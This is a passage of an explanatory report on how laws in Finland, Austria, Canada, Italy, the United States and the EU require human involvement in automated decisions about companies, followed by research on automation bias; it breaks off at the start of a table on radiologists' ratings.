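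An automated decision at Customs gives the company what it claimed, which isn't always what it should have received. If an importer enters the wrong code and declares its lamps at twice the correct duty, the software may well approve the mistake. The company can then request an administrative review. Since January 2024, software has been able to grant such a request if it contains a new claim or new evidence. An official must issue any decision that rejects the request or departs from it.

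Some decisions involve both an official and software. An official in the corrections unit may assess a case that needs individual consideration and send the company a proposed decision. If the company accepts the proposal or does not reply by the deadline, the software confirms it. The official exercises judgement before the software acts, so the automated step is largely administrative.

This seems a sensible way to use officials' time. An official handles nearly every refusal without the company having to ask, while Customs avoids reviewing millions of routine approvals. The weak point is a mistaken approval, such as the release of undervalued goods, because nobody is likely to object to it. Customs therefore sends officials some cases that software could have decided, chosen partly at random and partly on risk criteria.

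Before Customs introduces or changes an automated process, it also publishes an implementation decision that gives the reasons and names the decision-maker. A company can therefore find out who is responsible for the system, even though no official approved the company's declaration.

### What an Austrian official's approval adds

Austrian procedural law still requires a human to approve every decision. The Austrian government's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) to a bill of June 2026 describe this approval as an act of will by the authority in each case, and acknowledge that it rules out full automation. The courts, however, consider it enough that an official approves sending the decision.

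If licensing software produces 400 refusals overnight instead of the usual 40, the official who releases them in the morning may notice that something is wrong and hold them back. A court can also question her afterwards. But she can do all this without opening any of the files, and then she won't learn about the sensor on the technician's bench. Her approval adds accountability and a chance to stop an obvious failure, so it is closer to supervision than to a review of each case.

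Some Austrian laws already allow automated decisions without human approval. Jančát cites tax decisions on late payment, annual income tax adjustments, and study grants that need no further investigation of the facts.

The Austrian government's bill, the *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, would extend this to any type of case that a regulation designates, provided the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology make that type suitable for full automation. Unlike German law, the bill would not expressly bar full automation of decisions that involve discretion. Finnish Customs limits itself to rules written in advance. The bill would not require this of authorities, but the system would have to be sufficiently traceable.

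Austrian authorities would also have to test the system before using it, document the test, continually check that its decisions are lawful and be able to intervene. They would have to state in each decision that it was fully automated.

A company that disagreed with a decision could object within two weeks. Its objection would void the decision at once, and the authority could not fully automate the new one. The bill lists no required grounds for an objection, so the company could get a human involved without first showing that the software was wrong. That is a considerable advantage over an ordinary appeal, in which the decision often stands until the company wins.

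The advantage is greater against some decisions than others. If the authority has fined the soup company, an objection removes the fine. But if it has refused to renew the company's licence, removing the refusal only makes the application undecided again, and the plant may still have to close on Friday when the old licence runs out.

It is also unclear how much an official would have to do the second time. The bill rules out a shortcut that lets authorities decide without investigating first, so the company should get an ordinary procedure. But the official could run the same software on the same readings and approve the result, and the decision would no longer count as fully automated. The company's objection would then lead to the kind of human approval that the bill is meant to replace.

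The authority could also cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months, and a human would again have to take part in the new decision. This would help if the authority's checks found a fault that had affected hundreds of companies, most of which had not objected.

Parliament was due to debate the bill in autumn 2026. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works called for clear limits in *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung, oder warum KI-Bescheide klare Grenzen brauchen* (2026), an open letter to members of the constitutional committee. It urged particular caution with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content.

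### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government makes human involvement depend on how much is at stake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds departments whose software makes administrative decisions about clients, or assessments related to those decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes clients as "individuals or businesses". One of its examples is permission to market a drug, which a company would normally apply for.

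Like the Slovak ruling on traders' risk scores, the directive covers software that only helps an official. It applies if the system gives the official a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the application. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a person to the process, although an organisation can avoid Article 22 that way.

The directive has large gaps, though. It covers about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department has significantly modified them. The directive also excludes software that only calculates or applies straightforward criteria set out in law.

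This last exclusion is almost the reverse of the German rule. Section 35a permits full automation only where the law leaves no room for judgement, whereas Canada's directive exempts software that replaces no judgement. The directive would probably not cover software that applies a fixed temperature limit to cold stores, so the soup company would have to use an ordinary appeal to explain about the sensor.

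A department whose system falls under the directive must complete an impact assessment early in the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including up to 55 for data and 52 for the impact of the decision. The rest are for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. If the department's measures earn at least 80% of the points available for them, the department deducts 15% from the risk score.

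The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system on one of four levels. The last two columns below give the requirements in the directive's April 2023 version.

| Level | Expected impact | Score | Final decision | Approval to operate the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, usually brief and reversible | 0–25% | Software may decide | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, usually short-term and likely reversible | 26–50% | Software may decide | No special approval |
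| III | High, often lasting and difficult to reverse | 51–75% | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high, often permanent | 76–100% | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

At Level III and above, the process must also include specific points where a human intervenes before the final decision. The Secretariat amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior accountability among the changes. Under the Secretariat's 2026 guidance on the questionnaire, the extent of human involvement still depends on the level.

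The scoring makes it harder for decisions about companies to reach Level III. Software that refused licences and received every available point for impact and type of decision would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%. Unless it scored highly elsewhere, it would be at Level II and could refuse licences alone. In practice it would receive fewer points for impact, because the questions cover dignity, privacy and health as well as economic interests. It would also receive no points for the question about personal information. A system with no points for data could not exceed 67%, which rules out Level IV.

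Good safeguards can also remove the need for a human to make the final decision. A system with 95 points scores 56%, which puts it on Level III. The deduction for safeguards lowers this to about 81 points, or 48%, and software may then make the final decision. This may be reasonable if careful testing prevents more errors than an official would catch. But the deduction depends on the department's total score for safeguards, not on whether those safeguards could replace a human in that type of case.

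A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so the less it knows about its system, the less human involvement it may have to provide. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can at least notice a suspiciously low score.

Requiring a human to decide does not ensure that the human ever disagrees with the software. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which set out proposals before the directive was amended, would have departments record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the software's output with a different decision. If officials had overridden none of 5,000 licence refusals, someone could ask whether the software was really accurate enough to need no corrections.

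The directive's main limitation for the company is that it is an internal government rule. Departments must tell clients about existing routes of appeal, but the directive does not create new ones. A department that breaks the directive answers to the Treasury Board.

### Bidders for Italian public contracts

Italy has extended a principle from data protection law to companies. Article 30 of its 2023 Public Contracts Code encourages public buyers to automate their work where possible, including with AI. If a buyer automates a decision, every affected person or firm that competes for public contracts has the right to know this and to receive meaningful information about the logic used. The article also prohibits leaving the decision to the algorithm alone. A person must contribute to the process and be able to check, validate or refute the automated decision.

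This wording closely follows the case law of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country. Some teachers had to move to distant provinces and could not find out why. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court held that teachers and judges had to be able to examine how the algorithm worked. In judgment 8472 that December, it derived the requirement of a human contribution from Article 22 of the GDPR. It also saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, and so rejected the distinction on which Germany's section 35a depends.

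Unlike the teachers, most bidders are companies and so are not data subjects. If software excluded the construction firm from a tender because it confused the firm's director with a convicted namesake, the firm could insist on a human contribution under Article 30 of the Italian code. It could do the same if the software had misread its turnover. The article also lacks the GDPR's exceptions for contract, consent and legal authorisation.

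The official's duty is less clear. If a contribution "capable of" refuting the decision means that someone with the power to reverse the exclusion must examine it, the firm has a valuable safeguard. But a buyer might argue that an official only needs to have been able to intervene, even if she never looked. That would be close to the weak British test for the intelligence services, and the firm could lose the contract without anyone having read its file.

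### Federal agencies in the United States

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. These include effects on the civil rights of an "individual or entity", or on their access to credit or important government services. The definition can therefore cover a decision about a company. It also covers significant effects on critical infrastructure and public safety, which may not involve any identifiable person or company.

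Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. The memorandum also requires timely human review and an opportunity to appeal, where appropriate. But that requirement refers to affected individuals and omits the words "or entity", which appear in the definition of high-impact AI. A company could therefore meet that definition and still have trouble claiming the appeal.

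Whether the American rules apply also depends on the technology. A customs system like Finland's, which only follows rules that people wrote, would probably not count as AI under the memorandum, even if it refused a company's goods.

### Reviews by two law commissions

Neither England and Wales nor New Zealand has a general code of administrative procedure to which its parliament could add a section like Germany's. If the soup company were in Leeds, it would have to rely on any right of appeal in the licensing statute and on judicial review.

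The Law Commissions of New Zealand and of England and Wales both have reviews under way. In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, which raised, among other problems, how to challenge a public decision when the system behind it is too opaque for anyone to explain the result. In September 2025, it included automated public-sector decision-making in its programme of future work. If either body recommends rules for public decisions in general, companies could gain a right to human review.

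## What human involvement do European rules on AI and online platforms require?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 and its laws on online platforms both apply to decisions that use no personal data. The AI Act mainly requires human supervision, while the platform laws mainly provide for human review on request.

The two sets of rules also fill different gaps. The AI Act covers some decisions about power grids, lifts and water supplies, but very few about companies. The platform laws protect companies, but only in their dealings with platforms.

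### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk without using any personal data. Its classification depends mostly on the purpose intended by its provider, the organisation that develops it and places it on the market. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* sets out two conditions. The system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and safety law must require an independent body to assess that product. Software that stops a lift when its vibrations indicate a failing brake could meet both conditions without recording anything about the passengers.

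A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act. Most entries in that list concern decisions about people, such as recruitment and asylum, but point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to *Recital 55*, these components are included because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

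The definition of "safety component" therefore matters, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) tightened it in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

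A program that forecasts demand to help a utility buy electricity more cheaply would normally fall outside this definition. A program that disconnects districts to stop a failure from spreading is much more likely to fall within it. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Emergency disconnection fits that description because the grid normally runs without it.

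The recital excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. A software agent that closes a port because it classifies the port as unsafe is therefore probably not high-risk, even in a large data centre. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* does give the fire alarm controls in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, describes this category as narrow.

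The Act also applies only to AI. According to its Recital 12, this excludes systems that carry out rules defined only by people. On this reading, a relay that disconnects a district whenever the grid's frequency falls below 49 hertz is not AI, though the district loses power just as it would if a machine-learning model had disconnected it.

Annex III gives companies little protection. It covers software that assesses the creditworthiness of people but not of companies, and it has no entry for business licences, customs rulings or public tenders. The authority could use a machine-learning model to revoke the soup company's licence and would have no oversight duties under the Act.

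The July amendment took machinery out of the Act's ordinary rules and required the Commission to add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation instead, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's design rules, including Article 14 on human oversight. But the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system. The maker of an AI-controlled press, for example, will have to design it so that someone can oversee it. The factory owner will have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent person to do so, though workplace safety law may impose a similar duty.

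### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that arise when the system works as intended. For example, software that correctly cuts power to a district to save the grid still endangers patients there who are on ventilators, and the provider has to take that into account.

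The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable an overseer to do. Suppose Maria works in a utility's control room, where an AI system chooses which districts to disconnect in an emergency.

- **Understand and monitor.** Maria must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves oddly. If nobody has tested it with two transmission lines out of service, she needs to know that.
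- **Doubt.** She must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence.
- **Interpret.** If the system displays "82" beside a district, she must be able to tell whether this is a probability, a load in megawatts or a place in the queue.
- **Disregard.** She must be able to decide not to use the system, or to ignore, override or reverse its output, for example by reconnecting a district with a hospital in it.
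- **Stop.** She must be able to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. Switching off the grid's emergency protection is not safe in itself, so the provider would need a fallback, such as fixed relays.

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and the provider is the first to judge what that means. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of software that shuts off gas to a town might decide that a person should confirm every shutdown.

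If the provider's instructions require that confirmation, the deployer has to comply, because Article 26 obliges deployers to use a system according to its instructions. Deployers can therefore have a duty of prior review that does not appear in the Act. But providers have a commercial reason to leave this requirement out, since a system that needs less staff is easier to sell.

### What the deployer must do

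The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A utility would not comply if it assigned oversight to a trainee who has to phone her manager before she can reconnect a district. "Support" could plausibly include enough colleagues and enough time, though the article mentions neither.

The July amendment did not change this duty, so the people who oversee a high-risk system must still be competent for that task. The amendment did weaken a more general duty. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

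The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. After a power cut, those logs may be the only way to find out why the software disconnected one district rather than another.

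Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. It sets no minimum number of overseers and no limit on how many systems one person may watch. It also does not require deployers to count overrides, so a utility might not notice that an overseer never overrode the software.

### What the Act does not require

Neither article requires a person to review each output. Maria could let the system disconnect 300 districts over the winter without reviewing any of its choices, and the utility could still comply, as long as she was competent, monitored the system and could step in.

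Article 14 concerns the oversight that a system's design makes possible. Where lawmakers wanted people to check individual outputs, they wrote that requirement explicitly. However, oversight must also be "effective", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. On a strict reading, a very dangerous system that nobody ever checks is not under effective oversight. That argument has some force and could persuade a regulator to demand a confirmation step in a particular case.

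Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires human verification for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Article 26 also prohibits police from relying solely on a match from recorded material to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

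Both exceptions are about identifying people, so the Act leaves the amount of case-by-case review to the provider and the deployer for any high-risk system that handles no personal data. The Act is based on the assumption that training and good design can help people in Maria's position resist automation bias, but whether they do resist it is an empirical question.

### The right to an explanation

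Article 86 gives people affected by some AI-assisted decisions a right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not give them a right to human review, but the explanation may show them what to object to.

The right does not cover critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies to the high-risk systems in Annex III "with the exception of systems listed under point 2", which are the safety components in electricity, water and so on. The patient on a ventilator therefore can't use it to ask why her district lost power. The right also does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product, such as a lift. Article 86 therefore excludes both of the main categories under which a system without personal data can be high-risk.

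It is less clear whether a company can use Article 86. The right belongs to "any affected person", and lawyers often use "person" to include companies. The wording in Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people about high-risk AI, is "natural persons", so the different wording in Article 86 could be deliberate. Companies also have some fundamental rights, such as the rights to property and a fair trial.

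On the other hand, Article 86 requires the person to consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and health and safety make sense only for people. A neighbouring provision expressly includes companies. It allows "any natural or legal person" to complain to the authorities about an infringement, as Steptoe notes in *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*. Lawmakers could have repeated those words in Article 86 if they had wanted it to have the same scope.

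The question will seldom arise, because Annex III mostly concerns decisions about people. But it could arise in court. Annex III includes AI that helps judges apply the law to the facts, and a company that loses a lawsuit has an interest in knowing what such a system contributed. The company can probably ask for an explanation, since its right to a fair trial is at stake and nothing in Article 86 clearly excludes it.

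The right to complain under Article 85 is useful in more cases but gives the complainant less. A frozen-food company that lost its stock in a power cut could complain to the authorities that the utility had no competent overseer. The authorities could then act against the utility, but Article 85 does not entitle the company to a new decision or to compensation.

### When the rules apply

The oversight duties do not yet apply. The July amendment moved their start date for systems that are high-risk under Annex III, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

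Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the postponed provisions. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot rely on the Article 86 right before then.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market by the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's recitals, this exemption covers the type and model, not just the individual unit. For example, if a manufacturer lawfully sells one copy of its grid software in November 2027, a private utility could buy an identical copy in 2031 without either company having to meet the oversight requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

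### Standards and guidance on oversight

Article 14 gives little detail on how to achieve any of this, and the EU expects technical standards to supply it. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers.

A standard on human oversight exists only as a draft. The German standards body DIN published its edition of prEN 18229-3, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The responsible European bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), describe an accelerated procedure in which a draft that gets a positive result at this stage can skip the usual final vote. They would then leave the comments for the next version. The first edition might therefore still contain a serious weakness that a hospital or consumer group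 had found in the draft.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft applies to every sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI on the market or put it into service. The draft is likely to help the company that builds the grid software more than the utility deciding how many people to put in the control room.

The process can produce finished standards. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that a standard on quality management took effect on 14 October 2026. But a provider with good procedures for documentation and testing can still give the people overseeing its system a screen they can't understand.

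The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. The July amendment added Article 26 to the subjects the guidelines must cover, which could help utilities, but set no deadline for the guidance on that article. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), published for comment, deal with the preliminary question of which products contain high-risk AI. The Spanish AI agency AESIA has already written a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. It is based on the 2024 text of the Act, but the July amendment did not change Article 14.

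### Complaints to online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, protects companies as well as people. If a platform removes a company's content, makes it less visible or suspends the company's account over alleged illegality or a breach of the platform's terms, it must give the company at least six months to complain free of charge. Platforms that are micro or small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff, are generally exempt.

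People and companies that report content can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so complaints can reveal mistaken approvals too. For example, a lamp maker that reports a counterfeit can ask the platform to reconsider if it refuses to remove the listing, even though the counterfeiter has no reason to complain.

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Supervision alone might allow software to decide while a manager watched the overall figures, but the ban on solely automated decisions requires more. Recital 58 supports this reading because it calls for human review wherever a complaint system uses automated means. The better interpretation is that a person has to consider each complaint, though software may sort the complaints and suggest answers.

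The DSA, like Article 22 of the GDPR, does not specify how much the human reviewer has to do, so a platform might satisfy it with a nominal review.

### Copyright and terrorist content

Article 17(9) of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive applies to services that share large amounts of copyright material uploaded by their users, such as video platforms. Users must be able to complain when a platform blocks or removes their uploads, and these decisions are subject to human review. The directive excludes online marketplaces from this rule. If a copyright filter blocks a furniture company's advertisement on a video site, the company can rely on Article 17(9). If a marketplace removes the same video from a product page, the company has to use the Digital Services Act (DSA) instead.

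The sentence on human review probably requires a person to review a removal only after a complaint, although it could be read as covering every removal. It appears in a paragraph about complaints, and reviewing every removal on a large video platform would be very expensive. Germany's implementing law explicitly requires impartial natural persons to decide complaints.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, a 2022 judgment on Article 17, the CJEU said that a filter which might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. A platform therefore has to limit mistaken removals from the start, and cannot rely only on a complaint procedure to correct them.

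The Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021 comes closer to requiring human checks before anyone objects. Under Article 5, a national authority can find that a hosting service is exposed to terrorist content, for example after repeated removal orders. The service must then take measures against such content, but it can choose which ones. If it uses technical tools, it must have safeguards, in particular "human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that isn't terrorist content.

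The word "verification" suggests that someone checks the results, which is more than Article 14 of the AI Act requires. Such a check could help a news company whose footage of an attack resembles propaganda, even if the company does not complain. But the regulation does not specify whether the check must come before removal or cover every item, so a service could argue that checking samples is enough.

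### What may remain of the Platform-to-Business Regulation

Companies that sell to consumers through platforms have additional rights under the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation. Article 4 requires a platform to give a seller specific reasons before or when it restricts or suspends a listing. Article 11 requires larger platforms to run a complaint system for sellers and answer each complaint individually. The regulation does not require a human to decide, so the DSA protects sellers better on that point.

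Article 11 also covers more kinds of decisions than the DSA's complaint system, which is limited to restrictions for illegal content or breaches of the platform's terms. If software moves a seller from the first page of results to the ninth because it predicts fewer sales, the seller probably cannot complain under the DSA. Article 11 covers any measure by the platform that relates directly to its service and affects the seller, which can include a change in ranking.

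The Digital Omnibus would remove some of this protection. The Commission proposed to repeal the regulation but keep a few provisions until the end of 2032. According to a Council of the EU note, the April 2026 compromise text would instead keep the rules on terms and conditions, ranking, differentiated treatment and enforcement indefinitely. Articles 4 and 11 would still end on 31 December 2032, and the provisions on mediation would end as soon as the amendment took effect.

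If Parliament accepted the April version, a seller in 2033 would still have a right to know the main factors that determine its ranking, but would lose its clearest right to complain to the platform about the ranking itself. The DSA would still provide for human review of removals.

### How often complaints succeed

The DSA makes platforms publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These figures need careful reading, as an older example from copyright shows. In its first copyright transparency report, from 2021, YouTube said that Content ID, its system for matching uploads to copyright works, had made about 722 million claims in six months. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims, but won about 60% of the disputes.

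Uploaders are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case, so the 60% rate among disputed claims cannot be applied to all claims. Some uploaders would not have noticed a claim, cared about it or dared to challenge it, so the absence of a dispute in more than 99% of cases does not show that those claims were right. The figures are also weak evidence about human review by the platform, because a Content ID dispute goes first to the copyright owner, and the uploader can win if the owner does not respond in time.

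Review on request takes much less work than checking every claim. At five minutes each, checking every claim from those six months would have taken about 60 million hours, while checking only the roughly 3.7 million disputes would have taken about 308,000 hours.

Regulators have begun to examine whether complaint systems work. In October 2025, the Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta, partly because Facebook and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users explain their case or submit evidence. The finding was not about whether a human had decided the appeals, but a reviewer who receives no explanation or evidence from the user often has only the material the software already had.

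### A removed listing, from notice to human decision

Suppose that Northern Lamps, a limited company in Gothenburg, sells a desk lamp through a large online marketplace. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, compares the product photo with pictures of recalled goods and finds a close match with a lamp whose plug overheats. The marketplace's software then removes the listing.

The DSA allows a platform to remove the company's lamp listing automatically, without a person approving it first, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect the company. Automatic removal seems right in this case, because if the lamp does overheat, it could start a fire before a reviewer arrives at work.

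The marketplace must send Northern Lamps its reasons by the time the removal takes effect. These must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, whether software detected the listing or made the decision, and how to complain. The company needs to know that the problem is a resemblance to a particular recalled lamp. "Your item breaches our safety policy" would not be enough, because the company might then send proof of its trademark when it should send a photograph of the plug.

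The owner files a complaint, attaches the lamp's test certificate and explains that the two manufacturers buy the same housing but use different plugs. The marketplace may use software to translate the complaint, put it in the product safety queue and recommend an answer, but Article 20(6) does not allow the software to reject the complaint on its own.

The complaint then reaches Jonas, who works on product safety for the marketplace. If he sees only the two photographs and the classifier's score of 97%, he will probably confirm the removal, since the lamps look almost identical. If he opens the certificate, he can compare the model numbers and see that the recall concerns a different plug. He also needs the power to restore the listing. Article 20 requires the marketplace to reverse its decision without undue delay when the complaint gives sufficient grounds.

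If Jonas rejects the complaint, the marketplace must give its reasons and mention other ways to challenge the decision. Northern Lamps can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which normally has 90 days to decide but cannot bind either side. The company can also go to court.

Suppose instead that Jonas restores the listing on Friday. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for answering complaints, so three days may well be acceptable. The company has lost three days of sales, and perhaps its place in the search results. It can seek compensation under the DSA only for damage caused by a breach of the DSA. A marketplace that made an honest mistake, explained it properly and corrected it promptly may not have breached the DSA.

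## How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The share of a machine's mistakes that people catch varies widely between experiments. In one flight simulation, nearly every pilot acted on a false fire warning, while students in another noticed more than half of the events their computer aid failed to announce. People also replace some of a machine's correct outputs with wrong ones, so review can add more mistakes than it removes when the machine is fairly accurate.

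Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly with pilots, doctors and people who search images. They use the term "automation bias" for both following a machine's wrong advice and overlooking what it missed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of the Act's mention of the term.

### Following wrong advice and overlooking what the machine missed

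Suppose the grid software in Maria's control room recommends cutting power to a district, and her map shows a hospital there. If she agrees anyway, she makes a commission error, which means following wrong advice despite evidence against it. If a transformer overheats without the software raising an alarm, and she never looks at the temperature display, she makes an omission error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, takes this distinction from aviation research. The distinction matters because a remedy for one error may not help with the other.

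*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on target while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

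Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students with the aid missed these events 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. On another six events, the aid recommended the wrong response. Students followed the recommendation 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it, and almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong recommendations.

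The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 events correctly on average, against 83.7 for those who didn't. But the aid was right about 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. On average, the students correctly handled between five and six of the 12 events it got wrong but mishandled about five of the other 88, so they did barely better than the aid alone.

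Trained pilots make such errors too. Aviation Today (2000) reports on simulated flights in which the warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots had heard beforehand about five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all shut the engine down anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough reason to do so. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested pilots in simulated flights and found that the pilots were likely to remember confirming signs that had not been there. An official's sincere statement that she checked a file is therefore weak evidence that she did.

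Omission errors are a particular problem when software chooses which cases a person sees. Officials at Finnish Customs, for example, cannot catch a mistake in a declaration that the software never sends them, even if they are alert.

### Why people defer to a machine

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews the research with a focus on healthcare. The longer review in Goddard's thesis draws on 74 studies and identifies misplaced trust as possibly the strongest cause of the bias.

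People learn how far to trust a system from its record. A clerk who has checked 500 refusals and found no mistakes has good reason to expect none in the next one, and checking it carefully would usually waste her time. Several studies in the review found that people became complacent with a highly reliable system, and some monitored a less reliable one better. This is a problem for using human review as a backstop, because reviewers may become less attentive as the software improves.

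Workload matters because checking takes attention that people need for other tasks, though the evidence on this is less consistent. Several studies associate heavy workloads and time pressure with more reliance on the machine, but in one of them harder cases led people to examine the data more closely.

People also tend to make less effort when they share a task, and Skitka thinks the same can happen when they share it with a computer. The students in her experiment who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had stopped paying attention may have decided afterwards that the aid was partly responsible.

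These causes can combine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. An example would be an official who sends out refusals drafted by a usually reliable system while also answering phone calls near the end of the day.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

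People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, even when no computer advises them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

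Experts show the same effect as volunteers. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists who are expert at reading mammograms (breast X-rays). WBUR (2011) reported before the paper came out that they missed 30% of the cancers when the images came up in their ordinary work, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% of the same cancers when they read all 100 test cases in one sitting and half of the cases were cancers. Wolfe warned that the 30% does not measure how well the radiologists normally perform, because the test included many difficult cases, so the important result is the difference between the two rates.

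Among rare items, people miss the rarest most often. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

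None of these people were checking a machine's decisions, and spotting a mistaken licence refusal is different from spotting a gun in a suitcase. But a reviewer who goes through 1,000 outputs to find the 20 that are wrong has a similar problem. So does an engineer who approves a software agent's changes to a server when nearly all of them are harmless. If the software improves until only two outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

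### Doctors, officials and bankers

Experience is less help in catching a machine's mistakes than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

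| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
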